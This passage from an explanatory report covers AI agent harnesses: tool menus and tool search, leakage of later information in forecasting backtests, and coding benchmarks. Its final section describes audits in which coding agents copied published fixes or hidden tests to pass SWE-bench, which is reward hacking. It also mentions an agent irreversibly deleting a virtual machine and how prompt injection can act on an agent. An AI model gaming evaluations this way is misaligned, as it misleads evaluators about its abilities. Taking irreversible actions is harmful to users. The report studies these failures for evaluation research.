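| All tools | 83% | 100 | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Top 5 by keyword | 61% | 5 | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Top 10 by keyword | 72% | 10 | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| All runnable tools | 65% | 5.7 | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest path | 99% | 1.9 | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool | 99% | 1 | 0.01 | 2,405 |

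The keyword menus sometimes left out the tool the agent needed. The model had to choose exactly one tool from the menu, so in those cases it could only make a wrong call.

More surprisingly, the models did worse with the menu of runnable tools than with all 100, even though that menu should always have contained the right tool and only about five others. This may be because tools for later steps help a model predict what the task will involve. If the update tool is missing, creating a new event may look like the only way to carry out the request.

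The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of the tasks with all the tools and 94% with only the next one. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task either way, so the filter only reduced its token use from 24,858 to 1,819 per task and prevented a few stray calls. Showing the whole path worked as well as showing only the next tool, so most of the gain came from removing tools that the task never required.

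### Had the filter already solved the task?

The harness received the exact goal and a correct contract for every tool, and its search worked out which tools to use and in what order. When the model was shown a single tool and told to choose one, it only had to fill in the inputs. A simple program that called whatever tool the filter showed might have scored close to 100% without a language model.

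The scoring also favoured the filter. Each task had one approved sequence of tools, and Babu and Iyer acknowledge that this can penalise valid alternatives. For the dentist request, checking whether the user is free at 4 PM counts as a wrong call, although a careful assistant might do so. Under their rules, a task fails if the agent chooses a tool with no prepared response. Wrong calls cannot all have caused failures, though, because Amazon's Nova 2 Lite averaged 1.1 per task with the full menu and still completed every task.

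The contracts are also simpler than real tools. They treat known facts as permanent, so they cannot express that deleting an event makes its ID useless. The filter checks only whether an ID is known, so if the search returned the wrong dentist appointment, the harness would still show the update tool next.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that when a company can write down a procedure in advance, a weak model will make fewer mistakes if ordinary software enforces the order of the steps.

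### A larger benchmark

*ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) repeated the comparison with seven models and catalogues of 25, 100 and 250 tools. The models completed 32.1% of the tasks when they saw every tool and 85.7% when they saw only the next tool. Average token use fell from 56,062 to 1,125 per task. With the other four menus, they completed between 22% and 24% of the tasks, fewer than with the full menu.

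One of those four was the causal path, which had scored 99% in the earlier experiment under a different definition. The earlier menu contained the roughly two tools on one shortest path, while the new one contained the roughly 26 that might appear on some valid path. Known facts never become false, so an agent can run almost any runnable tool first and still reach the goal. The new menu was therefore nearly the same as the menu of runnable tools, and both scored 24.0%. This result is weak evidence about whether showing a model the next few steps harms performance.

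Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 62.2% of the tasks with the causal filter, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed all of them. Sonnet usually had only one tool to choose from, so difficulty choosing between tools cannot explain its failures. Babu and Iyer note that models differ in how they format tool calls and follow instructions. Errors of these kinds may also have lowered the scores with the full set of tools. If so, the gain of 54 points overstates how much the models struggled to choose.

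### What if the goal is unclear?

Real requests do not come with a formal goal. "Take care of this email" could mean summarising it, drafting a reply, archiving it or deleting it. Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, therefore added a step that lists possible goals and gives each a confidence score. In its simplest form, the harness asks the user a question if the highest score, p₁, is too low or too close to the second highest, p₂:

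p₁ < τ or p₁ − p₂ < δ

If τ is 0.6 and δ is 0.2, for example, scores of 0.5 for drafting a reply and 0.4 for archiving would trigger a question. Like any other tool, the question has a contract, which is that it requires an unclear goal and produces a clear one.

Babu and Shukla tested seven models on 120 tasks with a catalogue of 32 tools.

| What the model saw | Tasks completed | Runs that pursued the wrong goal |
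|---|---|---|
| All 32 tools | 53.5% | 0% |
| The next tool for the most likely goal | 80.1% | 19.4% |
| The next tool, or a question if the goal was unclear | 97.0% | 2.5% |
| The next tool for the correct goal, supplied in advance | 99.5% | 0% |

If a filter guesses the user's goal wrong, it hides the tools for the right task, and the agent can carry out the wrong one without difficulty. Asking the user clarifying questions prevented most of these failures, but the harness also asked an unnecessary question in 16.8% of the runs with clear requests.

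The gain again depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 29.2% with all the tools to 98.3% with the new filter, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose only from 97.5% to 100%. The low average with all 32 tools is also hard to interpret. The models completed 71% of the ambiguous requests but only 30% of the clear ones, so something other than unclear goals must have caused many of the failures.

The harness still needed correct contracts and a prepared set of possible goals. In the test, the answer to one question always supplied the missing information, but a real user might answer vaguely or change the request.

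### How long should a list of tools be?

Few harnesses have contracts for all their tools. A more common approach is to rank the tools by how well they match the request and show the model the first few. The chance of success is then

P(right tool chosen) = P(shown) × P(chosen if shown)

A longer list raises the first probability and tends to lower the second. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) measured both at Meta, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a catalogue of 370 functions and 120 test requests. It compared fixed-length lists with an adaptive one, for which a small program used the ranking scores to decide when to stop adding tools.

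| List | Average length | Right tool shown | Chosen if shown | Chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Five tools | 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The list of five produced about two more correct choices out of 120 requests than the adaptive lists, although Repantis and colleagues emphasise that Claude chose better from the adaptive lists. The accuracy figures cover different requests, because those where the adaptive list left out the right tool didn't count towards Claude's accuracy. The excluded requests were probably harder on average. In the 23 cases where the ranking put the right tool between second and fifth, Claude chose correctly 61% of the time with the list of five and about 48% with the adaptive list.

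The 78 requests for which the right tool ranked first are better evidence that extra tools do harm, because every list contained the right tool. With five tools to choose from, Claude picked the wrong one four times. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, because the catalogue includes near-duplicates such as "calc_area_triangle" and "calculate_triangle_area".

The adaptive program favoured short lists because of how it was trained. Including the right tool earned a larger reward when a random list of the same length was less likely to include it. A random list of K tools from a catalogue of N includes the right one with probability K/N, so a list that included it earned log₂(N/K) points. With a catalogue of 500 tools, that is 7.4 points for a list of three and 2.3 for a list of 100. The reward did not depend on whether Claude then chose the right tool.

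The best number of tools to show also depends on how they are ranked. On another dataset, keywords were a poor guide to the right tool, and the program showed 81 of 100 tools on average. With a ranking based on meaning, it showed only two or three.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 99% Success Paradox* that tests of tool selection can be misleading when the catalogue is small. Suppose five of an agent's 58 tools are relevant to a task, and a test passes any list that includes at least one of them. A random list of 20 tools would pass 89% of the time, but it would include the one tool the agent needs next only 34% of the time.

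### Letting the agent search for tools

A harness can also let the agent choose which tools to load. With Anthropic's tool search, the model starts with a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any other tools the developer keeps loaded. When the model searches for "github", for instance, the harness adds the descriptions of a few matching tools to the context. In one of Anthropic's examples, this cut the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to about 8,700.

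In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool catalogues, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points, but it had fewer failures to correct. Search removed about half of the failures for Opus 4 and two fifths for Opus 4.5. Anthropic sells the feature and does not describe the test tasks, so it is hard to tell how far the figures apply elsewhere. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded, and expects tool search to help less when an agent has fewer than ten tools or uses all of them in every session.

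Searching for tools during a task can work much better than searching once at the start, because a request often does not mention the tools it requires. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches in a simulated software company with more than 18,000 tools. When the task description was the search query, the first 20 results contained only 16.2% of the required tools. GPT-4.1, writing its own queries as it worked, found 44.9%, even though it retrieved fewer than 14 tools on average.

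In one run, an agent found a tool for sending a message, saw that it required a username, and searched for another tool to look one up. The causal filter uses the same kind of reasoning, but here the model worked out the dependency from the tool's description.

Weaker models were much worse at searching for tools. GPT-5 scored 52.3 out of 100 when it had to search and 54.5 when given exactly the tools it needed. GPT-5-mini scored 32.1 and 49.3, and better search software did not help it noticeably. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with the exact tools but failed when it had to search. In a third of these failures, it chose a tool that only looked suitable, such as one that posts to a channel when the task called for a direct message. In half, it found the right tools but did not follow part of the instructions. They suggest that the longer context made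 the instructions harder to follow.

Coding agents use tool search too. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that originally loaded the descriptions of all its external tools. These descriptions took up as much as 40% of the context. Loading them only after a search reduced this to less than 5%.

Shortening tool descriptions can remove details that help an agent call the tools correctly. Anthropic found that adding examples of correct calls to the descriptions raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%. Showing the agent fewer tools leaves room to describe each one more fully.

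### Planning first, then acting

Coding agents often work in two stages, first reading the code and making a plan, then changing the code. In OpenDev, a planning sub-agent has tools for reading and searching files but none for editing the project. It writes a plan that lists the files to change, the steps and the risks. Once the user approves the plan, the main agent carries it out with the full set of tools.

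An earlier version of OpenDev had no separate planner. The main agent used one tool to enter a read-only planning mode and another to leave it. Sometimes it failed to leave, and the user had to step in before the agent could edit anything. The planning sub-agent avoids this problem because its set of tools never changes. Bui reports no measurements of whether planning this way produces better code.

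This division is coarse, since the main agent can use every risky tool from the moment the user approves the plan. The causal filter hides each one until the task calls for it. Babu and Iyer also propose choosing the path with the lowest total of cost and risk:

score = Σ cᵢ + λ Σ rᵢ

Here cᵢ is the cost of each tool, rᵢ is its risk, and λ sets how much risk matters. With a large enough λ, the harness would choose three safe steps over two steps that include a permanent deletion. The main experiments used only path length, so they did not test this.

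In ToolMenuBench, a model with the full menu was shown risky tools about 207 times per task, counting each tool again at every step. The causal filter reduced this to 0.7. These figures measure opportunities for harm, and agents rarely acted on them. In the 102-task experiment, with all the tools available, models sent, changed or deleted something too early only about three times per 100 tasks.

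A badly chosen short list of tools can be worse than showing every tool. In ToolMenuBench, models acted too early 0.87 times per task when they saw only the top five tools by keyword match, compared with 0.04 times when they saw all the tools. The short list probably often included a tool for a later step but not the one needed first.

Rare mistakes can still be serious. In one test by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine and could not undo the deletion. Hiding the deletion tool would prevent such an error only if no other tool could delete the machine. A coding agent that can run commands can delete files without a special tool, so OpenDev also blocks certain dangerous commands and can require the user's approval for others.

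Hiding a tool gives only temporary protection against prompt injection. An agent with no email tool cannot obey a malicious instruction to email a document. But if the instruction is still in its context when the email tool becomes available, the agent may obey it.

### Removing tools or masking them

Changing which tools an agent sees can also be expensive. Tool descriptions usually come near the start of the context, so changing them breaks the prompt cache for everything that follows. Suppose an agent has 100 tools with 200-token descriptions and a history of 100,000 tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices ($8 per million new tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones), reading all 120,000 tokens from the cache costs about $0.02. If the harness removes all but one tool, the context shrinks to 100,200 tokens, but the provider has to process them all again, which costs about $0.80.

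This problem did not arise in Babu and Iyer's first experiment because the model received a list of known facts at each step instead of the full history, which left little to reprocess. Their token savings may not lower the bill for an agent that works for hours in one context.

The company behind Manus, a general-purpose agent, advises developers to mask tools instead of removing them. All the tool descriptions stay in the context, but the harness prevents the model from choosing certain tools. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the harness can set that probability to zero for any token that would begin a forbidden tool's name. The start of the context does not change, so the cache still works.

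Masking blocks a tool as firmly as removal does, but it saves no context space. The tool's description stays in the context, so the model may plan to use a tool that it cannot call yet. The developer also needs a way to restrict the model's output, which not every provider offers.

Tool search preserves the cache in a different way. The harness adds new descriptions only after the model has searched for them, so the instructions and core tools at the start stay the same. Tools can't be removed this way, because deleting a description would break the cache. A planning sub-agent avoids the problem because it has its own context and a fixed set of tools. But the main agent does not see everything the planner read, so it has to rely on the written plan or read the files again.

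## Can an agent be held to what was known on a given date?

When researchers test an agent on a past event, they have to limit what it can know, not just hide risky tools to limit what it can do. Even a harmless tool such as web search can spoil the result by revealing the outcome.

The most reliable way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait. As Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, this can take months or years, which is too slow for developers who want to compare each new model with the last. Developers instead use backtesting, in which they pick a past date, ask the agent about events whose outcomes became known after it, and score the answers at once. Finance researchers backtest trading agents by having them trade at old prices. Coding agents raise a related problem when the fix for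 the bug they are asked to repair is already public.

### What evidence is allowed?

A backtest should allow only point-in-time evidence, meaning what was publicly available on the cutoff date. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) express the rule with three dates:

T ≤ C < R

T is the model's training cutoff, the last date its training text is supposed to cover. C is the cutoff date for evidence, and R is the date the outcome becomes known. A model with a training cutoff in January can be tested on an April election with an evidence cutoff in March, but a model with a training cutoff in June cannot, because it may already have learned the result.

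Information from after the given date can reach an agent through the model's training or through what the agent retrieves during the test, and each route needs its own defence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the first parametric leakage and the second feature leakage.

A figure for the right date can still contain later information, because organisations revise their data. Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer give the original numbers. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) re-examines a comparison in which a Google forecasting system used revised data while a forecast from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the figures available at the time. Of 1,430 forecasts, the nine with the largest revisions accounted for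 20% of Google's reported advantage.

The choice of questions can also give away an answer. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An agent that knows it is being tested in 2025, on questions that already have answers, can rule out "yes" because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used set. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

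### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the agent gave for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An agent that gives a candidate an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if she wins and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if she loses. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

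### What gets past a date filter?

Many researchers enforce the cutoff date with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus and used the day each question opened as its cutoff date. The filtered searches returned 38,879 pages, about 100 per question. A language model then rated each page from 0 (no useful information from after the cutoff) to 4 (gave away the answer).

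For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. The ratings are approximate, since the model agreed exactly with human reviewers on only 76% of a sample of 134 pages, though most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. A question also counted even if only one page in 100 leaked, so an agent that reads only the first few results would probably find the answer less often.

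El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks helped by having OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions. The questions opened after the model's training cutoff, so any leakage should have come from the pages.

| What the model read | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.244 |
| Pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with strong hints or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
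| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

More than 70 clean pages barely improved the score compared with no search, while about five leaking pages cut it by more than half. But El Lahib and colleagues chose these 93 questions because an answer had leaked, so the table overstates the effect on an ordinary test. If the 41% of questions with a leaked answer gained this much and the rest gained nothing, the average score would improve by about 0.055. Real searches also mix leaking pages with clean ones, which could dilute the effect.

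Later information can get through a date filter when a page changes after publication. For a question that opened in November 2021, on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter returned a database from 2017 that now listed launches through 2023. Sidebars can also reveal later information. The same search returned a 2016 article with nothing newer in its main text, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

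Some pages carry the wrong date. One page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which answered a question about whether the alliance would gain a member before 2024. A page can also reveal an answer by what it omits. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentioned no war, so the model could infer that none had occurred.

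Google results for questions with older cutoff dates were more likely to contain later information, probably because the pages had had longer to change. About 46% of the results for questions from 2021 contained such information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

### Which defences close which route?

| Defence | Stops leakage from training? | Stops leakage from retrieval? |
|---|---|---|
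| The search engine's date filter | No | Partly |
| A second model that checks each result | No | Mostly |
| A frozen archive of old pages | No | Yes, except for hindsight in how pages are ranked |
| Questions from after the training cutoff | Yes, if the stated cutoff is right | No |
| A model trained only on earlier text | Yes, if the text is correctly dated | No |
| An instruction to ignore later events | Not reliably | No |
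| Checking each claim in the agent's reasoning | Partly | Mostly |

Filters work better in combination. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used four: a date filter on the search engine, a language model that checked each result for later information, date limits on the tools that fetch data, and a block on web pages where the outcome might appear. A different model audited 2,272 search results and judged that the first model had caught 320 of 341 leaks but had also discarded 577 (about 30%) of the harmless results.

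The 21 missed leaks made up only 1.5% of the results the agent saw, but they affected 14 of the 76 questions (18%) for which it had searched the web. When an agent reads many pages, even a low rate of leaks can affect many forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues point out that discarding leaky pages can introduce another bias. Before its update, a discarded article may have contained evidence for the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time would have read that evidence, but the tested agent never sees it and may do better as a result.

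### How much does the filter change the score?

Ma and colleagues tested agents on 300 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions whose outcomes became known between March and September 2026. Each question's cutoff date was one day before its outcome. The harness passed this date to the search tool, so the agent could not change it. A second model then read the search results and discarded any that mentioned anything after the cutoff date. This model was not shown the question, so it could not discard results based on which answer they supported.

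In a separate comparison, four models answered the same questions under three conditions. Random guessing would score about 34 out of 100.

| Model | No search | Date filter and content check | Date filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Leaving out the content check added 13 to 16 points. The best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark were only 11 points apart, so a difference in filtering could easily outweigh a difference between models.

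Not all of those points came from leakage. The content check kept only 40–43% of the results. It was designed to discard pages that mentioned scheduled events or speculated about the future, although a forecaster could legitimately have used them. It also made mistakes, such as judging a September 2025 page to be later than an April 2026 cutoff. An agent with all the legitimate evidence and no leaks would probably score between the values in the last two columns.

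In an audit of 10,000 results that had passed the check, GPT 6.1 Sol found 137 leaks. Human reviewers confirmed all of them and found no others in a sample of 1,000 results that the model had judged clean. A sample of that size could still miss a leakage rate of up to about 0.3% among the results judged clean, or about 30 more leaks. In the four-model comparison, about seven results per attempt passed the check, so at a leakage rate of 1.37%, about 9% of attempts would include at least one leak if leaks were spread at random.

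The check could not help when the recorded date of the outcome was wrong. In one question, the agent had to name the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The recorded outcome date was June 8 and the cutoff was June 7, but a race report naming all three drivers appeared on June 7. One version of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts, while another version did not search and was wrong each time. Because the permitted evidence contained the answer, the question measured whether the agent searched for it.

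### Does a frozen archive solve the problem?

A researcher can avoid the live web by saving pages before the outcome and letting the agent search only those copies. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compares such an archive with live search, where a date filter and a language model review the results. It uses the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

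Higher scores are better, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 50. Agents with live search scored at most 1.5 points higher than the same models with the archive. For example, a rise from 70 to 71.5 corresponds to a fall in the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.081. This suggests that the review removed most of the useful leaks, unless the archive also held better legitimate evidence, which would hide part of the leaks' effect. The review processed about 3 billion tokens and cost about $1,200.

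An archive prevents later edits, but it contains only what someone saved. Even when every page is old, the search ranking can hint at later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A simpler search system that matches words would avoid this problem, but it might find less useful evidence.

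### What the model already knows

The simplest defence against leakage from training is to use only questions from after the training cutoff. This leaves few questions for the newest models, and the stated cutoff may be wrong. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for its August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model at first answered Paleka and colleagues that it had no information about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of November 15. This may have been a guess, because in October the press had discussed a possible November visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date instead.

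A model's release date does not limit the information its harness can add later. The standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024. A researcher who tests a chatbot through its public app may therefore expose the model to later information even without running a search.

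Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date would be easier, but it did not work when *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested it with nine models and 470 Metaculus questions. If it had worked, a model should have done equally well on questions whose outcomes became known before its training cutoff and those whose outcomes became known after.

One possible reason is that models mix up the order of events. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) first checked that GPT-4.1 could give the year of each event, then asked it to put the events in order. It ordered two events correctly every time, five events 45% of the time, and ten events 10% of the time. GPT-5 made no mistakes at medium or high reasoning effort, so this is less of an obstacle for newer models. But even when a model can date an event correctly, information about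 that event can still influence its forecast.

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before the cutoff date. This requires reliably dated text, a great deal of computing, and a separate model for each date. Talkie, an extreme example, was trained only on text up to 1930, but Murphy considers it too small to forecast reliably.

### Look-ahead bias in finance

Finance researchers call the use of later information look-ahead bias. A trading agent may seem to make excellent choices in a backtest because its model was trained on data that showed which shares went up.

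Benhenda (2026) tested this in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, where agents managed a portfolio of five large technology stocks for six months in 2021 and six months in 2024. The standard models' training data covered the 2021 period, but the 2024 period fell mostly or entirely after their training cutoffs. Buying and holding the stocks returned about 25% in both periods. Three standard models beat that return by 14 to 21 percentage points in 2021, but in 2024 they ranged from 3 points below it to 4 points above. Three commercial models with a stated training cutoff of January 2020 did about equally well in both periods, and the largest beat the buy-and-hold return by 6 points in 2021 and 7 in 2024.

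The pattern fits look-ahead bias, but two periods and five stocks are not much evidence. The results of simple trading rules also changed by as much as 11 points between the periods, even though these rules use no language model and so could not have memorized anything. A rule that bought recent winners beat the market by 8 points in 2021 and 6 in 2024, about as well as the largest date-limited model.

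Another option is to hide which company the evidence is about. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman cite earlier research that found masking company names in headlines effective, but other studies found that models could recognise companies from details in longer documents. Masking also doesn't stop the agent from retrieving later news, so a backtest needs at least one defence against what the model learned in training and another against what the agent retrieves. *FinForesight* (2026), a test for financial research agents, sorts questions by each model's training cutoff and audits what the agents retrieve.

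### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

Instead of checking only what goes into the context, a harness can check the reasons an agent gives for its forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) developed a method for this in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*:

1. The agent searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with its reasons.
2. A checker splits the reasons into separate claims and determines when each became public.
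3. If any claim is too recent, the agent searches for other evidence, and the checker reviews the new reasons.
4. A final call to the model receives only the question and the approved claims, and makes the forecast.

To measure leakage, they estimated each claim's influence by rerunning the forecast with different sets of claims. The leakage rate is the share of total influence that comes from claims the agent should not have known. If three claims have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second is too recent, the rate is 30%.

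On 1,942 questions from before its training cutoff, Qwen3.5-35B had a leakage rate of 5.2% and an accuracy of 80.5% (100% minus the Brier score) with only an instruction about the date. Adding date-filtered search raised leakage to 13.1% and accuracy to 85.4%. Checking the claims then cut leakage to 1.8% and lowered accuracy to 83.9%, so the agent kept most of the benefit of searching. On questions from after the cutoffs of all three models tested, date-filtered search still produced leakage rates of 17–19%, which confirms that retrieval can leak by itself.

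The loss of accuracy depends on how much a forecaster could have known at the time. In one task, the model had to predict, as of December 2019, how five stocks would rank by return over the next six months, which included the first months of the pandemic. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average. With only the date instruction, the model scored 0.704. Date-filtered search raised this to 0.724, but with a leakage rate of 73%. Checking the claims lowered the score to 0.613, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a correction rather than a loss. In US Supreme Court cases, where earlier rulings provide much of the useful evidence, every method scored between 0.81 and 0.84.

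Even 0.613 may be too high, because 12% of the remaining influence still came from leaked claims. The checker also can't detect why the agent chose the claims that passed. A model trained on data about the pandemic could select facts from November 2019 that favour the stocks that later did well, and every one of those facts would have been available at the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks the model's knowledge without removing it.

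### Can researchers correct a leaky score?

A common test for leakage from training compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does better on the older questions, researchers suspect it remembers the answers. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed this test is unreliable. They gave five leading models only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after their training cutoffs, then split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the models did better on the earlier half, although they could not have learned any of the answers.

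The likely reason is that a model with a January training cutoff has more legitimate information about what might happen in March than about what might happen in September. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* also compares questions from before and after the training cutoff, so recency may explain part of the difference it found.

Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate leakage from recency and skill. One solution is to use a comparison model that could not have learned any of the answers but whose performance changes with recency in the same way as the tested model's. Suppose the tested model has a Brier score of 0.15 on old questions and 0.22 on new ones, while the comparison model has 0.20 and 0.23. The tested model got worse by 0.07 and the comparison model by 0.03, so leakage accounts for the remaining 0.04, and the tested model's adjusted score on the old questions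 is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. This method overstates the leakage if the comparison model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge.

Even a partial memory can improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage moves a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the outcome. If the honest Brier score is b, leakage improves it by

b × w × (2 − w)

Suppose the model would forecast 40% without leakage and the event happens, so b is 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome raises it to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09. That drop is three quarters of the improvement from remembering the answer perfectly. The formula also implies that leakage helps most on questions the model would otherwise get badly wrong.

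Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by training two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that certain news-style documents stated outcomes in only one copy's text. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth, though the formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

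They also looked for a sudden drop in performance at the training cutoff, since performance should decline gradually without leakage. They compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two related models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage, although only 60 of the questions came from before that date. Adding 0.078 to GPT-5.5's score would not reliably correct it, because this method can overestimate the effect of leakage. In the experiment with the two copies, it gave 0.052 when the true average improvement was 0.024. The estimate was too high because most of the planted outcomes were "no", which taught the model to lean towards that answer and made its later forecasts worse.

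Their tests of other current models found no significant leakage. But most of these tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11, so they might have missed the improvement from planting 16 documents per question.

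## What do coding agents do when the fix is within reach?

Benchmarks for coding agents have the same problem as backtests, because most of them use bugs that programmers have already fixed. In SWE-bench, the best-known family of benchmarks, each problem pairs a bug report from GitHub, a site that hosts open-source projects, with the change that fixed the bug. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its work. Some of those tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, while others check that the rest of the program still works. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public problems that often require changes to several files, and SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 problems in nine programming languages.

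These tests set the cutoff just before the fix, but the fix is still on the project's website. It may also be on the agent's machine, because rewinding a code repository to an old version does not delete the newer ones. In 2025, researchers at Meta reported that agents on SWE-bench were reading those newer versions. The benchmark's maintainers have since removed them from the test environments.

### Cursor's audit

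In June 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, published an audit of how often agents look up the fix (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). A model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and was shown the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the repository's history.

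One agent found a web page that displayed both the fix and the hidden tests. Another obtained the hidden tests and copied the error message they required into its code. In a problem from 2019, an agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of the program installed on its machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution.

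Jain then reran the tests in a stricter harness, which replaced the repository's history with a single version and blocked network access except to approved sites that supply software packages.

| Test | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
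| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro. On the Multilingual test, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the standard harness but by only 6 in the strict one, so more than half of the newer model's apparent progress disappeared.

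### Did the agents need the answer?

An agent may look up a fix that it could have written itself. If the audited runs passed at the reported rate of 87.1%, about 55% of all runs passed with a retrieved fix. The score fell by only 14 points in the strict harness, so the agent could probably have passed about three quarters of those runs without looking up the fix.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report a similar result for a revised version of the test. One leading model copied the published fix on 351 of the problems it solved, and it still solved 237 of those after they blocked GitHub. They also describe a separate repair of the test, in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, so random variation between runs can't explain much of the drop.

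Some of the lost points may reflect faulty problems rather than weak coding. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems were broken, and withdrew the company's earlier recommendation of the test. In many of them, the hidden tests require details that the description omits. In one problem, agents were instructed to fall back on an application's folder name, "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". An agent that follows the description fails, while one that has read the fix knows to remove ".app".

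### What else did the strict harness remove?

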